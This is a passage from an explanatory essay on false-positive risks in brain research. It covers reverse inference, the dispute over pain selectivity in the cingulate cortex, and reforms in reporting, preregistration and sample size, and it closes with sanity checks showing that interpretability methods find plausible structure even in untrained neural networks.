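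The same rule limits what Lindstrom could have learned from the insula. Suppose love always activates the insula, and the insula is active in a third of studies that have nothing to do with love. The Bayes factor is then 1/(1/3), or 3. If love activates the insula less reliably, the factor is lower.

### Region size and the sorting of mental processes

The figure of 2.3 also depends on where the researcher draws the region's boundary. Poldrack repeated the search with cubes of different widths around the same point. The last column shows the posterior probability that each Bayes factor would produce from a prior of 0.1.

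| Width of cube | Bayes factor | Probability of language, starting from 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 4.5 | 0.33 |
| 12 mm | 2.4 | 0.21 |
| 20 mm | 2.3 | 0.20 |
| 40 mm | 1.7 | 0.16 |

A larger cube includes more tissue with other functions, so more experiments unrelated to language activate some part of it. The part of the frontal lobe that researchers often call Broca's area has about the volume of a 28 mm cube, so an inference from "activity in Broca's area" is probably weaker than one from activity in the 20 mm cube. Smaller regions give stronger evidence, but a 4 mm cube is no larger than a single voxel in many scans. Brains differ in shape, so it is difficult to match a location that exactly from one person to another.

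Researchers can also start from a higher prior by choosing a task that is likely to engage the process, or by collecting behavioural evidence. Poldrack cites a study of moral dilemmas, some of which involved harming someone directly, such as pushing a person off a bridge to save several others. The researchers inferred from brain activity that these personal dilemmas engaged emotion more than impersonal ones. In the personal dilemmas, people also took longer to judge the act appropriate than inappropriate, while the reverse was true for impersonal dilemmas. The delay suggested that people were overcoming an emotional reaction, which made the inference about emotion more credible.

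A harder problem is deciding which comparisons count as "language". Suppose that in 100 of the comparisons listed under memory, people silently repeated words to themselves, and that the region was active in 50 of them. If the database counted all 100 as language, the region would be active in 216 of 969 language comparisons and 149 of 2,253 others, and the Bayes factor would rise from 2.3 to 3.4.

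BrainMap divided cognition into a few broad categories, such as attention, language, memory and reasoning, with some subdivisions. Poldrack doubted that such coarse categories match the way the mind is organised. A region's actual function might not fit any of them. Weiskopf, in *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, imagines that Broca's area processes sequential information. It would then respond to many language tasks and to some tasks without words, and "language" would describe its function poorly, however large the database grew.

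### Larger databases, decoders and lists of processes

A single experiment compares only a few conditions, so it can't establish that a region responds to one process and not to dozens of others. To allow wider comparisons, Yarkoni and colleagues released a program in 2011 called Neurosynth, which automatically collects from published articles the coordinates of reported activity and the words the researchers used. *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies* (Poldrack and Yarkoni, 2016) reports that Neurosynth had grown to more than 10,000 studies and 360,000 activations. BrainMap, where people enter and label each study by hand, had about 2,600 fMRI studies.

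Neurosynth can produce a forward map, which shows where studies that use a term such as "pain" tend to report activity, and a reverse map, which shows where activity makes the term more likely. The two maps can differ greatly. Poldrack and Yarkoni describe an analysis of the front part of the insula, which nearly every kind of task activates. The reverse analysis linked this region most closely to switching between tasks and holding back responses. Its activity during other tasks may therefore come from something that all demanding tasks require.

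Because the analysis is automated, the program uses a word in an article as a stand-in for a mental process, and it can't reliably distinguish reported increases in activation from decreases.

Decoding instead uses the pattern of activity across the whole brain. Poldrack and Yarkoni report a 2009 study in which a classifier trained only on other people's scans identified which of eight tasks a person was doing. It was right more than 80% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. A later classifier chose among 26 comparisons between task conditions and was right more than half the time. Koyejo and Poldrack then trained classifiers to predict the mental processes that experts had assigned to those comparisons, and many of the predictions were fairly accurate.

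Testing a classifier on new people guards against the circular analysis that let one succeed on random numbers, but the results still depend on which options the classifier chooses between. Weiskopf describes a study in which a classifier learned to tell painful heat from harmless warmth, with 93% accuracy on both. The Bayes factor for pain is then 0.93/0.07, or about 13, which counts as strong evidence. But this factor applies only to a choice between pain and warmth, and does not account for how often the same pattern appears in people who are frightened, hungry or concentrating hard. *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* (2017) adds that there was little evidence that such classifiers work with new laboratories, experimental designs and populations.

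*How machine learning is shaping cognitive neuroimaging* (2014) presented decoding as a step towards principled reverse inference. Weiskopf disagrees, and distinguishes two kinds of reverse inference. Predictive reverse inference needs only a reliable sign that a process is under way, much as a doctor uses a blood marker to detect a disease. In functional reverse inference, the researcher also concludes that the active region carries out the process. Successful decoding alone does not support that conclusion. If two tasks require different hand movements, for example, a classifier can use motor cortex activity to distinguish them without detecting anything about the reasoning involved. In the study of eight tasks, classifiers could identify the task between 30% and 50% of the time from any one of dozens of separate regions.

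The weights that a classifier gives to voxels also don't show which regions contain information about the task. Suppose one region's reading is a useful signal plus noise, and a second region's reading is only that same noise. The classifier does best by subtracting the second reading from the first, so it will give the second region a large weight even though that region contains no such information.

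Better decoding also doesn't help if researchers disagree about what they are decoding. Poldrack and Yarkoni found more than 1,800 articles whose title or abstract mentioned a "working memory task", a phrase that assumes the task isolates a single process. In 99 abstracts the phrase referred to one popular test, the N-back, even though other researchers had seriously questioned whether it measures working memory. Molecular biologists avoid such confusion by giving each protein an entry in a shared database. The Cognitive Atlas is an attempt to do something similar for psychology, using a formal list of mental processes and the relations between them, called an ontology. Varoquaux, Schwartz and colleagues (2018), in *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping*, worked on the related problem of combining many experiments to describe each region's function precisely. An ontology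 makes disagreements easier to see, but psychologists still have to find out which of its entries correspond to anything in the brain.

### The dispute over pain in the cingulate cortex

The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex lies on the inner surface of each half of the brain. Researchers have linked it to pain, conflict between possible responses, executive control, and the detection of salient (attention-grabbing) events. Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015) tried to choose between these accounts in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*. They explained why forward inference can't decide between them, and used Neurosynth's reverse maps instead.

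They chose eight evenly spaced points in the region and compared the terms "pain", "executive", "conflict" and "salience". Pain passed their significance threshold at seven points, conflict at one, and the other two terms at none. Pain also had a significantly higher *z*-score than each of the other terms at all seven points. They concluded that, of the processes they had considered, only pain could be reliably inferred from activity in the region.

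Within days Yarkoni published a critique, *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain* (2015). Its main statistical objection is that a *z*-score measures the strength of the evidence for an association, not the strength of the association. The score rises with the number of studies, and researchers have studied pain a great deal. Yarkoni compares this with a trial of an antidepressant in 3,000 people and a trial of psychotherapy in 100. The drug trial may well produce the more statistically significant result even if the therapy works better.

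Lieberman and Eisenberger used *z*-scores because posterior probabilities are less stable for terms with few studies. Yarkoni agrees that these probabilities are less stable, but says the remedy is to wait for more data. At one point in the region, the posterior probability was higher for "experiencing" (86%) than for "pain" (82%) or "empathic" (81%).

These high percentages are easy to misread because Neurosynth's website calculates them as if every term appeared in half of all studies. Lieberman and Eisenberger warned that a value of 0.82 did not mean an 82% chance of pain. They regarded the even prior as an advantage because it stops common terms from overwhelming rare ones. An even prior is reasonable for comparing how well different terms fit a location, but someone who wants to know whether the people in a particular study felt pain has to use the real prior.

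*Still not selective* (Yarkoni, 2015) shows how much the choice of prior matters. The word "pain" appears in only about 3.5% of the studies in Neurosynth. Under the even prior, the map for pain shows probabilities of 70% to 90%. With a prior of 3.5%, most of the cingulate region reaches no more than 10%, which implies a Bayes factor of about 3 at most. A factor of 3 changes several priors as follows.

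| Probability of pain before the scan | Probability after activity in the region |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3% |
| 3.5% | 10% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 96% |

By comparison, "motor" appears in about 18% of studies. If activity at some point in the brain carried no information about movement, the probability for "motor" there would still be 18%, well above the 10% for pain. Yarkoni's maps do give "motor" a higher probability than "pain" throughout the region, although "pain" has the higher *z*-score in most of it. The 3.5% figure reflects what researchers choose to study and write about, so it is not the true prior either. Pain might be ten times as common in daily life. Yarkoni argues that reverse inference is impossible without a prior, and the right prior depends on what the people in the scanner were doing, so no database can supply it.

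Wager, Atlas and eight colleagues, including Poldrack and Yarkoni, then checked the claim without relying on word counts in *Pain in the ACC?* (2016). They read the titles and abstracts of 240 studies that reported activity within 8 mm of one of the seven points where pain had ranked highest, and recorded what each study was about. Pain was the topic of 12%. *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain* (2018) lists the shares for other topics: 19% for attention, 12% each for emotion and memory, and 8% for language. Wager and colleagues also cite recordings showing that only a small minority of individual neurons in the region respond to pain.

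Any such database may also be biased toward pain. Researchers can easily cause intense pain in a scanner with a heated plate, whereas a photograph meant to cause fear or disgust usually has a mild effect. Yarkoni points out that if a region played the same role in pain and in emotion, the stronger stimulus would still activate it more often, and the region would look selective for pain.

Lieberman and Eisenberger replied that they had claimed only a weak form of selectivity, in which pain activates the region more reliably than the other terms of interest. Yarkoni objected that "selectivity" means more than this, since people who like blue more than green may also like green. Whether the weak claim holds also depends on which terms are compared with pain. When Yarkoni compared terms directly, pain activated the region more often than emotion or touch, but did not clearly differ from salience,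 fear or the control of bodily functions such as heart rate. Nobody in the dispute denied that parts of the region respond more often to pain than to many other things, but a Bayes factor of about 3 is far too small to identify pain from the activity.

Lieberman and Eisenberger's 2003 study of social rejection reported the correlation of 0.88 that Vul and colleagues criticised. The two researchers also inferred, from activity in what they took to be this region, that social pain shares mechanisms with physical pain. According to Yarkoni, the reported location was actually in a neighbouring area involved in movement, where Neurosynth shows no significant association with pain. Yarkoni had once mislabelled the same area himself.

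### Reverse inference as a source of hypotheses

Researchers can still use reverse inference to suggest hypotheses, much as a doctor who sees a rash suspects measles and then orders a test. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning abduction, and Poldrack accepts that it may help scientists find new explanations. Two years before that critique, Poldrack and Wagner (2004) argued in *What Can Neuroimaging Tell Us About the Mind?* that reverse inference is strongest when researchers use it to form a hypothesis that later experiments can test, and weakest when they add it as an explanation after seeing the results.

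Their example concerns the old question of whether repeating words by sound is enough to create lasting memories or whether people must also think about what the words mean. Earlier studies had linked the rear part of a region in the left frontal lobe to the sounds of words, and the front part to their meanings. In a new experiment, activity in the rear part while people repeated words by rote predicted which words they later remembered. This suggested that processing the sounds contributes to memory.

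The inference is more persuasive than the one about iPhones because the researchers were choosing between two specific theories and had prior evidence about how the two parts of the region differ. It is still uncertain. Poldrack and Wagner acknowledge that some tasks involving meaning activate the rear part and some tasks meant to involve only sound activate the front.

A related defence limits the claim to a particular task. Poldrack and Yarkoni give the example that, when someone is known to be reading, a certain pattern of activity might indicate that the person is recognising written letters. The Bayes factor then has to separate letter recognition only from other processes that occur during reading, and the prior is already high. A region that responds to both letters and pain could still be informative if the reader is in no pain. But the argument works only if the researcher has correctly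 listed the other processes the task might involve. People respond more slowly when a memory task gets harder, and also when the pictures on a screen get smaller. Researchers would not attribute the second delay to memory, because they know what changed in the task. They often lack that background knowledge when they interpret brain activity.

Researchers now broadly agree that reverse inference needs evidence of selectivity, but still disagree about how much of that evidence decoding can provide. *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images* (2022) describes decoding as a hope for strengthening reverse inference. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* (2025), which deals with the legal and social uses of brain scans, repeats the older warning that a pattern found in anxious people doesn't show that someone is anxious if other mental states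 also produce it.

Large databases have made quantitative reverse inference routine. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* (2020) tells marketing researchers that a Neurosynth *z*-score can't establish that their inference is valid. *Characterizing functional modules in the human thalamus* (2022) used a Neurosynth decoder with every prior fixed at 0.5, so its percentages need the same caution as those on Neurosynth's website. A planned study of acupuncture, *Brain activities responding to acupuncture at acupoint in healthy subjects* (2025), will compare the activity it finds with a map of pain-related regions from Neurosynth. If the two overlap in the cingulate cortex, the researchers will still need other evidence, such as participants' reports, to tell whether the needles affected pain or only held participants' attention.

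## The safeguards neuroscience adopted

Correcting for multiple tests and using separate data for selection and measurement each fix one step of an analysis. Neuroscientists also changed how they plan, report and share whole studies, and how they check experiments that damage or silence part of a brain.

The cases described so far prompted only some of these changes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) says the salmon contributed to a larger reckoning in neuroscience, but credits preregistration, Registered Reports and larger samples to psychology and the social sciences. Those fields adopted them after the replication crisis, when many published results did not hold up. In one project, researchers repeated 100 psychology studies and replicated only 39. *Best Practices in Data Analysis and Sharing in Neuroimaging using MRI* (Nichols, Das and colleagues,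 2017) cites that project among the reasons for its guidelines, which were written for the Organization for Human Brain Mapping, a professional society. Its statistical advice draws on brain imaging's own failures, including the circular analyses that Kriegeskorte and colleagues had counted. The checks on lesions and silencing developed separately, mostly from animal experiments.

### Complete reports

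Readers can't judge a result unless they know how the researchers corrected it and what else they tried. The society's Committee on Best Practices in Data Analysis and Sharing (COBIDAS) therefore focused on reporting. It chose not to prescribe methods, because the right method depends on the question. The best experiment for detecting a response, for example, may be a poor one for measuring how the response rises and falls.

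The COBIDAS checklist has more than 100 items in seven areas, from experimental design to data sharing, according to INCF, an organisation that promotes standards for neuroscience data. The COBIDAS committee also asks researchers to report the analyses they tried without success. Otherwise, readers can't tell a cluster that appeared in one analysis out of five from one that appeared in all five.

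To measure how much was missing from published papers, Poldrack, Baker and colleagues read 65 recent fMRI papers in May 2016 for *Scanning the horizon* (2017). Only three reported entirely uncorrected results, a share close to the one Yeung found for 2017. But in 22 papers, they couldn't tell which correction the researchers had used, because the text gave only a general phrase such as "cluster-based correction". In nine papers, the researchers had done the main analysis in SPM or FSL but used another tool, usually one from AFNI, for the correction. Since SPM and FSL have their own corrections, Poldrack and colleagues suspected that some researchers were looking for a more lenient one. None of the 65 papers used a permutation test.

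These papers appeared too early to show whether the COBIDAS guidelines worked. The society has since extended the guidelines to recordings of the brain's electrical and magnetic activity. *Consensus recommendations for clinical functional MRI applied to language mapping* describes how a working group formed in 2017 adapted the principles for hospitals that use fMRI to map a patient's language areas. These adaptations show that specialists took the guidelines seriously, but not that the average paper became more complete. Even willing researchers may follow them only in part. In *Registered report* (2024), an fMRI study of ageing and memory for meanings, the researchers followed the checklist "as much as possible", explaining that full adherence would have required extensive extra work, such as measuring the participants' IQ.

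### Plans made before the results

In preregistration, researchers deposit a dated plan that gives the sample size, the software, the predicted outcome and the exact brain regions they will examine. They can still explore the data afterwards, but they have to label those analyses as exploratory.

The plan prevents researchers from choosing a hypothesis to fit the result. Poldrack and colleagues describe how a team can find weak activity in a brain region, search the literature for a paper that links the region to the task, and then write as if it had meant to look there all along. There are so many published studies that the team can nearly always find one that justifies the choice. With a Bonferroni correction, the threshold is 0.05/60,000 for a whole brain of 60,000 voxels and 0.05/200 for a region of 200 voxels, which is 300 times more lenient. The lenient threshold is valid only if the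 team chose the region before seeing the data.

Registered Reports go further by having reviewers assess the hypotheses and methods before the researchers collect any data. The journal guarantees to publish the study whatever the outcome, which also reduces publication bias. Miller's conflicting study of false memories, which never appeared in print, would have been published as a Registered Report. The study of ageing and memory was a Registered Report, and its plan came out in 2021 as *Age-preserved semantic memory and the CRUNCH effect*, three years before the results.

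Neither practice makes a bad method valid. A team could have preregistered a cluster test in 2014, followed its plan exactly, and still had a high chance of a false positive. Poldrack and colleagues recommend preregistration because it limits flexibility, but they cite no measured fall in false findings. Uptake has also been uneven. In 2022, *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* was still arguing for Registered Reports in preclinical neuroscience, the laboratory research that comes before trials in people.

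### Shared data and code

When researchers share their data and code, others can find mistakes that no reader could detect in the published paper. An early version of Poldrack and colleagues' own article contained two such mistakes, both software errors that changed its results. After discovering them, the team reviewed all its code and added automatic tests.

Early attempts at data sharing failed. According to *Data management and sharing in neuroimaging*, the *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience* began to require authors to share their MRI data in 2000 but had dropped the rule by 2006. Researchers were sceptical, preparing the data took a lot of work, and there was no standard way to organise them. *The brain imaging data structure* (2016) introduced such a standard, BIDS. BIDS specifies how to name and arrange files and where to record details such as stimulus timing, so a program written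 for one BIDS dataset can process another automatically. Researchers can also package their analysis software with the exact versions of everything it depends on, which lets others rerun it years later.

COBIDAS recommends that every study also share its unthresholded maps, which take up only about a megabyte each when compressed. Most brain-imaging meta-analyses use published tables that give only the peak of each cluster, so they lose most of the image, including weak effects that narrowly missed the threshold.

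The benefits of sharing data are well established. Eklund and colleagues could measure the real error rates of standard software only because other laboratories had made their resting scans public. But Nichols and colleagues wrote in 2017 that studies without shared data were still typical. NeuroVault, an online archive for brain maps, then held 450 public collections, while the field had published tens of thousands of fMRI papers. Researchers worried that competitors would use their data first, that someone would find an error, or that they would breach participants' privacy. Universities and funders also gave them little credit for the time sharing took. In *Fostering reproducible fMRI research* (2017), two journals promised to work with researchers to make results more robust, but a year later few imaging journals required data sharing.

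### Larger samples

In 2013 Button and colleagues estimated that the median power of neuroscience studies was "between about 8% and about 31%", as *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* quotes them. A study with 20% power misses a real effect four times out of five. Low power also makes the positive results less believable. If *R* is the odds, before the study, that an effect is real, and *α* is the significance threshold, then

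share of significant results that are true = (power × *R*) / (power × *R* + *α*)

Suppose one in five of the effects that researchers look for is real, so that *R* is 1/4, and the threshold is 0.05.

| Power | Share of significant results that are true |
|---|---|
| 80% | 80% |
| 21% | 51% |
| 8% | 29% |

Median statistical power was 21% across the 730 studies that Button and colleagues examined. Nord, Valton and colleagues (2017) reanalysed those studies in *Power-up* and found that a single median was misleading because power varied widely between subfields. It was especially low in studies that linked traits to individual genes chosen in advance. It was also extremely low where a meta-analysis had found no effect, which is unsurprising because even a huge study of a nonexistent effect will give a significant result only about 5% of the time.

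Poldrack and colleagues found that the median single-group fMRI study in 2015 had 28.5 participants, and the median study comparing groups had 19 per group. They calculated that the typical study could reliably detect only effects larger than about 0.75 standard deviations. In high-quality scans of 186 people doing a gambling task, only 10% of the voxels in the relevant regions had effects larger than 0.5 standard deviations.

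Studies that correlate brain features with personal traits need far more participants. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) used data on about 50,000 people from three large projects. Its main analysis correlated brain features with measures such as cognitive ability and mental health in 3,928 children. The median correlation, ignoring sign, was 0.01. The strongest 1% exceeded 0.06, and the largest that replicated in a separate sample was 0.16. By contrast, Lieberman and Eisenberger's study of social rejection had reported a correlation of 0.88 in 13 people.

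With 25 people, the 99% confidence interval around a correlation extended 0.52 in either direction, so two teams could reach opposite conclusions by chance. Attempts to replicate a correlation succeeded about 5% of the time with fewer than 500 people, and 25% of the time with nearly 2,000. Correcting for multiple tests can't make up for a small sample, and it made replication less likely because only badly inflated correlations pass a strict threshold in a small study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.06, researchers need about 2,200 people without a correction and 9,500 with a Bonferroni correction.

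Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, accepted these conclusions for single correlations but not for models that combine many brain measurements into one prediction. Marek and colleagues had found that the accuracy of such models was inflated too, but they had measured initial accuracy on the same people used to train the models. When Spisak and colleagues used cross-validation instead, the inflation disappeared. With a different algorithm, between 75 and 500 people were enough for five of the six characteristics they tested. One of the five was age, included only for reference, and only three of the six succeeded with the original study's algorithm. The scans were also unusually good and came from young adults in a single scanner. The number of people a study needs therefore depends on effect size and measurement quality, and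 is not always in the thousands. Marek and colleagues themselves exempt studies of lesions, treatments and changes within the same person from the need for such large samples, because the effects are larger.

Typical samples have grown slowly. Large studies became more common after 2012, but in September 2021 the median dataset on OpenNeuro, a public archive, still had only 23 participants. Some questions need samples that even the biggest laboratories would struggle to collect. *From big associations to big practices* (2025) concludes that most past studies of personality and the brain were far too small. By the standard calculation it uses, detecting a correlation of 0.05 takes about 3,100 people, and detecting one of 0.02 takes almost 20,000.

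### Controls for lesions

An animal that performs badly after brain surgery may be suffering from the anaesthetic, from the injury in general, or from damage outside the intended area. Experimenters therefore compare it with animals that had the same operation without the lesion, or a similar lesion elsewhere. Older techniques such as cutting and suction also sever nerve fibres that only pass through the area. *A robust role for motor cortex* describes toxins that kill the cells in the target area and spare these fibres. According to *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, silencing that spreads into neighbouring areas exaggerates the deficit, and silencing that misses part of the target may hide it.

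Even a clean lesion that impairs one task and spares another is ambiguous, because the impaired task may just be harder. Researchers therefore look for a double dissociation, which needs two regions and two tasks. The invented example below shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | Recognising faces | Reading words |
|---|---|---|
| No lesion | 95% | 95% |
| Lesion in region A | 60% | 94% |
| Lesion in region B | 93% | 62% |

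If the researchers had studied only patients with damage to region A, they might suspect that recognising faces is the harder task and any brain damage would affect it first. The patients with damage to region B rule this out, because they recognise faces well and read badly. The researchers still have to test the difference between the tasks directly. Poldrack and colleagues note that imaging researchers often call an effect selective because it is significant in one condition but not another, even though the two conditions may not differ significantly.

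Even a perfect double dissociation doesn't prove that the brain has a module for faces and another for words. Two games on the microprocessor can dissociate in the same way while sharing one adder. Suppose one game needs to add 8 and 8 as it starts, and another needs to add 1 and 1. In binary, 8 plus 8 is 1000 plus 1000, which needs a carry out of the fourth column, while 1 plus 1 needs a carry out of the first. If an experimenter breaks the fourth column's carry, the first game gets 0 instead of 16 and fails, but the second runs normally. Breaking the first column's carry does the reverse. Neither carry is specific to a game, so the experimenter has shown only that the games depend on different parts to different degrees. To learn what the parts do, the experimenter would have to vary the numbers and see which sums fail.

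Silencing an area tests whether a behaviour needs it, while stimulating the area tests whether activity there can change the behaviour in a predicted way. In the visual area MT, for example, many neurons respond most strongly to motion in one direction. *Predicting the effect of micro-stimulation on macaque prefrontal activity* reports that researchers have changed the direction an animal perceives by altering those neurons' activity. A general injury would be unlikely to produce such a specific change.

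The two methods together can also reveal a backup. *Methods matter* describes two structures involved in rapid eye movements, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus. Stimulating either one makes the eyes move. Permanently removing either one causes only a temporary deficit, which on its own might suggest that the structure is unimportant. Removing both causes a lasting deficit. Hu and colleagues describe a similar case in mice preparing to move. When experimenters briefly silenced a motor area on one side of the brain, its preparatory activity soon returned to normal. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to move, which suggests that the intact side had restored it in the first case.

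### Sudden silencing and off-target effects

Many neuroscientists preferred brief silencing to lesions because it gives the brain no time to compensate. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) showed that brief silencing can also mislead. The researchers trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Earlier experiments had shown that rats keep this skill after losing the motor cortex. But when the researchers silenced the motor cortex of five trained rats with an injected drug, performance collapsed. They later destroyed the motor cortex of one of these rats, and ten days afterwards it performed the sequence as well as before, without having practised in between.

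Otchy and colleagues also did the zebra finch experiments mentioned at the start, in which silencing the song region Nif with a drug ruined the song but destroying Nif did no lasting harm. The drugged birds' songs resembled the babbling of a young bird, or of an adult that has lost HVC, an area that receives signals from Nif, so the drug might have leaked into HVC. To check, the researchers injected the same dose above Nif, closer to HVC, and the song did not change.

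Otchy and colleagues then recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of it, HVC activity dropped sharply and some of the first songs were badly degraded. The song was back to normal by the second day, and the pattern of HVC activity had largely recovered by the third. Birds that lost more of Nif had larger initial changes in HVC activity. HVC therefore worked poorly until it adjusted to the loss of its usual input from Nif, but Nif was not supplying the song. The researchers call an area "permissive" if a behaviour currently depends on its activity but gets no essential information from it, and "instructive" if the area supplies such information.

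The experiment suggests a check for any claim based on sudden silencing. The researcher also makes a permanent lesion, waits several days without letting the animal practise, and tests it again. If possible, they also record from the areas that receive signals from the target, to see whether the silencing disrupted them.

However, an animal may recover from a lesion either because the area was never directly involved or because another area has taken over its work, as Quintana, Bounds and colleagues point out in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*. In the eye-movement experiments, for example, an animal that recovers after losing its frontal eye field may be relying on the superior colliculus. Otchy and colleagues ruled out relearning, and in the finches they could record HVC as it recovered. They could not make the equivalent recordings in the rats, because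 nobody had yet identified the circuits that control the skill.

The neuroscientist Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of controlling neurons with light, was not surprised by the findings. He told Reardon (2015), in *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, that the brain operates on several time scales, so any one manipulation may reveal only part of the picture. Quintana and colleagues have since designed a method to distinguish instructive areas from permissive ones, and *Neuroelectrophysiology-compatible electrolytic lesioning* (2024) describes a way to make a small lesion without disturbing the electrodes, so researchers can record the same tissue before and after the damage. *Toward Standardized Guidelines for Investigating Neural Circuit Control of Behavior* (2021) proposes common standards for such experiments. It warns, for example, that a manipulation that makes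 a rat press a lever for cocaine less often may have changed the rat's attention or motivation. Specialists clearly know about the problem, but these publications don't establish how many laboratories run such checks before they publish.

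## Explanations found in networks with random weights

The closest counterpart of the dead salmon in interpretability is an untrained neural network. Developers begin with random weights, which training then adjusts. Before training, a language model produces gibberish and has no learned mechanisms. If a researcher analyses such a network and still finds a convincing mechanism, the analysis or the researcher's interpretation of it is wrong. Random networks are also easy to produce, so a researcher can generate a hundred with the same architecture as the trained network and analyse each one in the same way.

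Adebayo and colleagues made this test well known in *Sanity checks for saliency maps* (2018). A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision, such as the outline of a bird in a photograph that the network labelled "bird". They replaced the network's weights with random ones and drew the maps again. The maps from some methods changed, but those from others still traced the outlines of objects, although the network could no longer recognise anything. Those methods were mostly picking out edges, which look like a sensible explanation to a person. Méloux and colleagues, who drew the comparison with the salmon, list later results of the same kind for probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits.

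### Readable features in untrained language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the test to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activity as a combination of a few features. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each size, they trained autoencoders on the activity of the normal model and of four altered versions.

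| Version | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Re-randomised | They replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread |
| Re-randomised except for token vectors | They did the same but kept the trained vectors that represent each token |
| Untrained | They used the weights that Pythia had before its training began |
| Noise control | They kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared |

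A larger language model then scored 100 features from each autoencoder. It read texts on which a feature was active and wrote an explanation, such as "days of the week". Next it read texts with some tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether those tokens activated the feature. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked text above a wrongly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

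For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, so a researcher could not have told from those scores alone whether the model had been trained. The noise control scored close to 0.5. Measures of how accurately the autoencoder reconstructed the activity were also closer between the trained and random versions than between either version and the noise control. In the smallest models, however, features from the random versions scored lower than those from the trained versions.

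The features themselves differed in a way that the score missed. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

entropy = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + …)

where each *p* is one token's share of the feature's activity. With logarithms to base 2, a feature that responds only to "Tuesday" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as it should if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models it tended to be lower, because many features responded to just one or a few tokens. A judge can easily apply an explanation like "the word Tuesday", so these features score well even though the network has done little more than pass the word along.

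Random layers can pass such structure along because of how they transform it. Suppose an input *x* combines a few of many possible directions, so that *x* = *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the directions and most entries of *z* are zero. A layer that multiplies the input by random weights *W* produces

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of *z* are active, so one can still search for them with an autoencoder. Heap and colleagues also found that small random networks gave fairly sparse outputs even when the input was noise without this structure. Random networks may therefore create some of the structure as well as preserve it, and the study does not establish which effect matters more in language models.

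Heap and colleagues object to using a high average score as proof that a sparse autoencoder's features reflect something the network learned. They do not conclude that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models, and they cite an earlier study of chess-playing models in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). An autoencoder has to learn a direction for each feature and when the feature should be active. The researchers fixed one of these at random values and trained the rest, then compared these autoencoders with ordinary ones on four standard measures.

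| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in activity that the reconstruction explains | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well explanations predict a feature's activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well individual features identify a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How well edits change one property and leave others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These scores are damaging, but one of the partly random versions could still learn a good deal. Its directions could move during training as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). A direction could therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with a target at a right angle to its starting point, far above the 0.02 or so that is typical for two random directions in the main model studied. The comparison shows that an autoencoder can do well on the four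 measures without learning its features freely, but not that random features are as good as learned ones.

One defence of sparse autoencoders is that they are useful. Researchers can steer a language model by adding a feature's direction to its activity, although simple methods did this better than autoencoders on the AxBench benchmark. *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), a web page about a satirical song on the dispute, mentions a reply whose title states that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. Successful steering would show that the features are useful, but not that the network itself computes with them. Méloux and colleagues add that a test of usefulness needs a null model, because without one a useless explanation may appear to pass.

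### Algorithms matched to random networks

Experiments that intervene on a network might seem safer because they test what its activity does, not just what information it contains. In causal abstraction, researchers propose an algorithm and test whether changes inside the network have the effects the algorithm predicts.

The sentence "Anna and Ben went to a café, and Ben gave the menu to" should continue with "Anna". A simple algorithm records whether the giver is named first or second, then outputs the other name. The record is "second" for this sentence and "first" for "Carl and Dora met, and Carl gave a book to". If the researcher changes the record for Anna and Ben from "second" to "first", the algorithm will output "Ben".

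The researcher tests the network with activation patching, copying the part of its activity that supposedly holds this record from the run on Carl and Dora into the run on Anna and Ben. The network passes if it now answers "Ben". Its interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests it passes.

The record is rarely stored in a separate set of neurons, so the researcher uses an alignment map, which converts the activity into new coordinates. One block of these coordinates is supposed to hold the record. The researcher swaps that block, converts the result back into ordinary activity, and lets the network finish. The map is itself trained to make the network pass these tests.

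*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task will match any network that performs the task, under fairly mild assumptions. The proof depends mainly on two. First, every input must produce a distinct pattern of activity in every layer, so that a sufficiently complex map can identify the input from the pattern, calculate the algorithm's record and place it in the right block. Second, every possible answer must have some pattern that produces it, so that the map can convert the altered block into a pattern that yields the answer the algorithm requires. The map then carries out the algorithm that the researcher attributes to the network.

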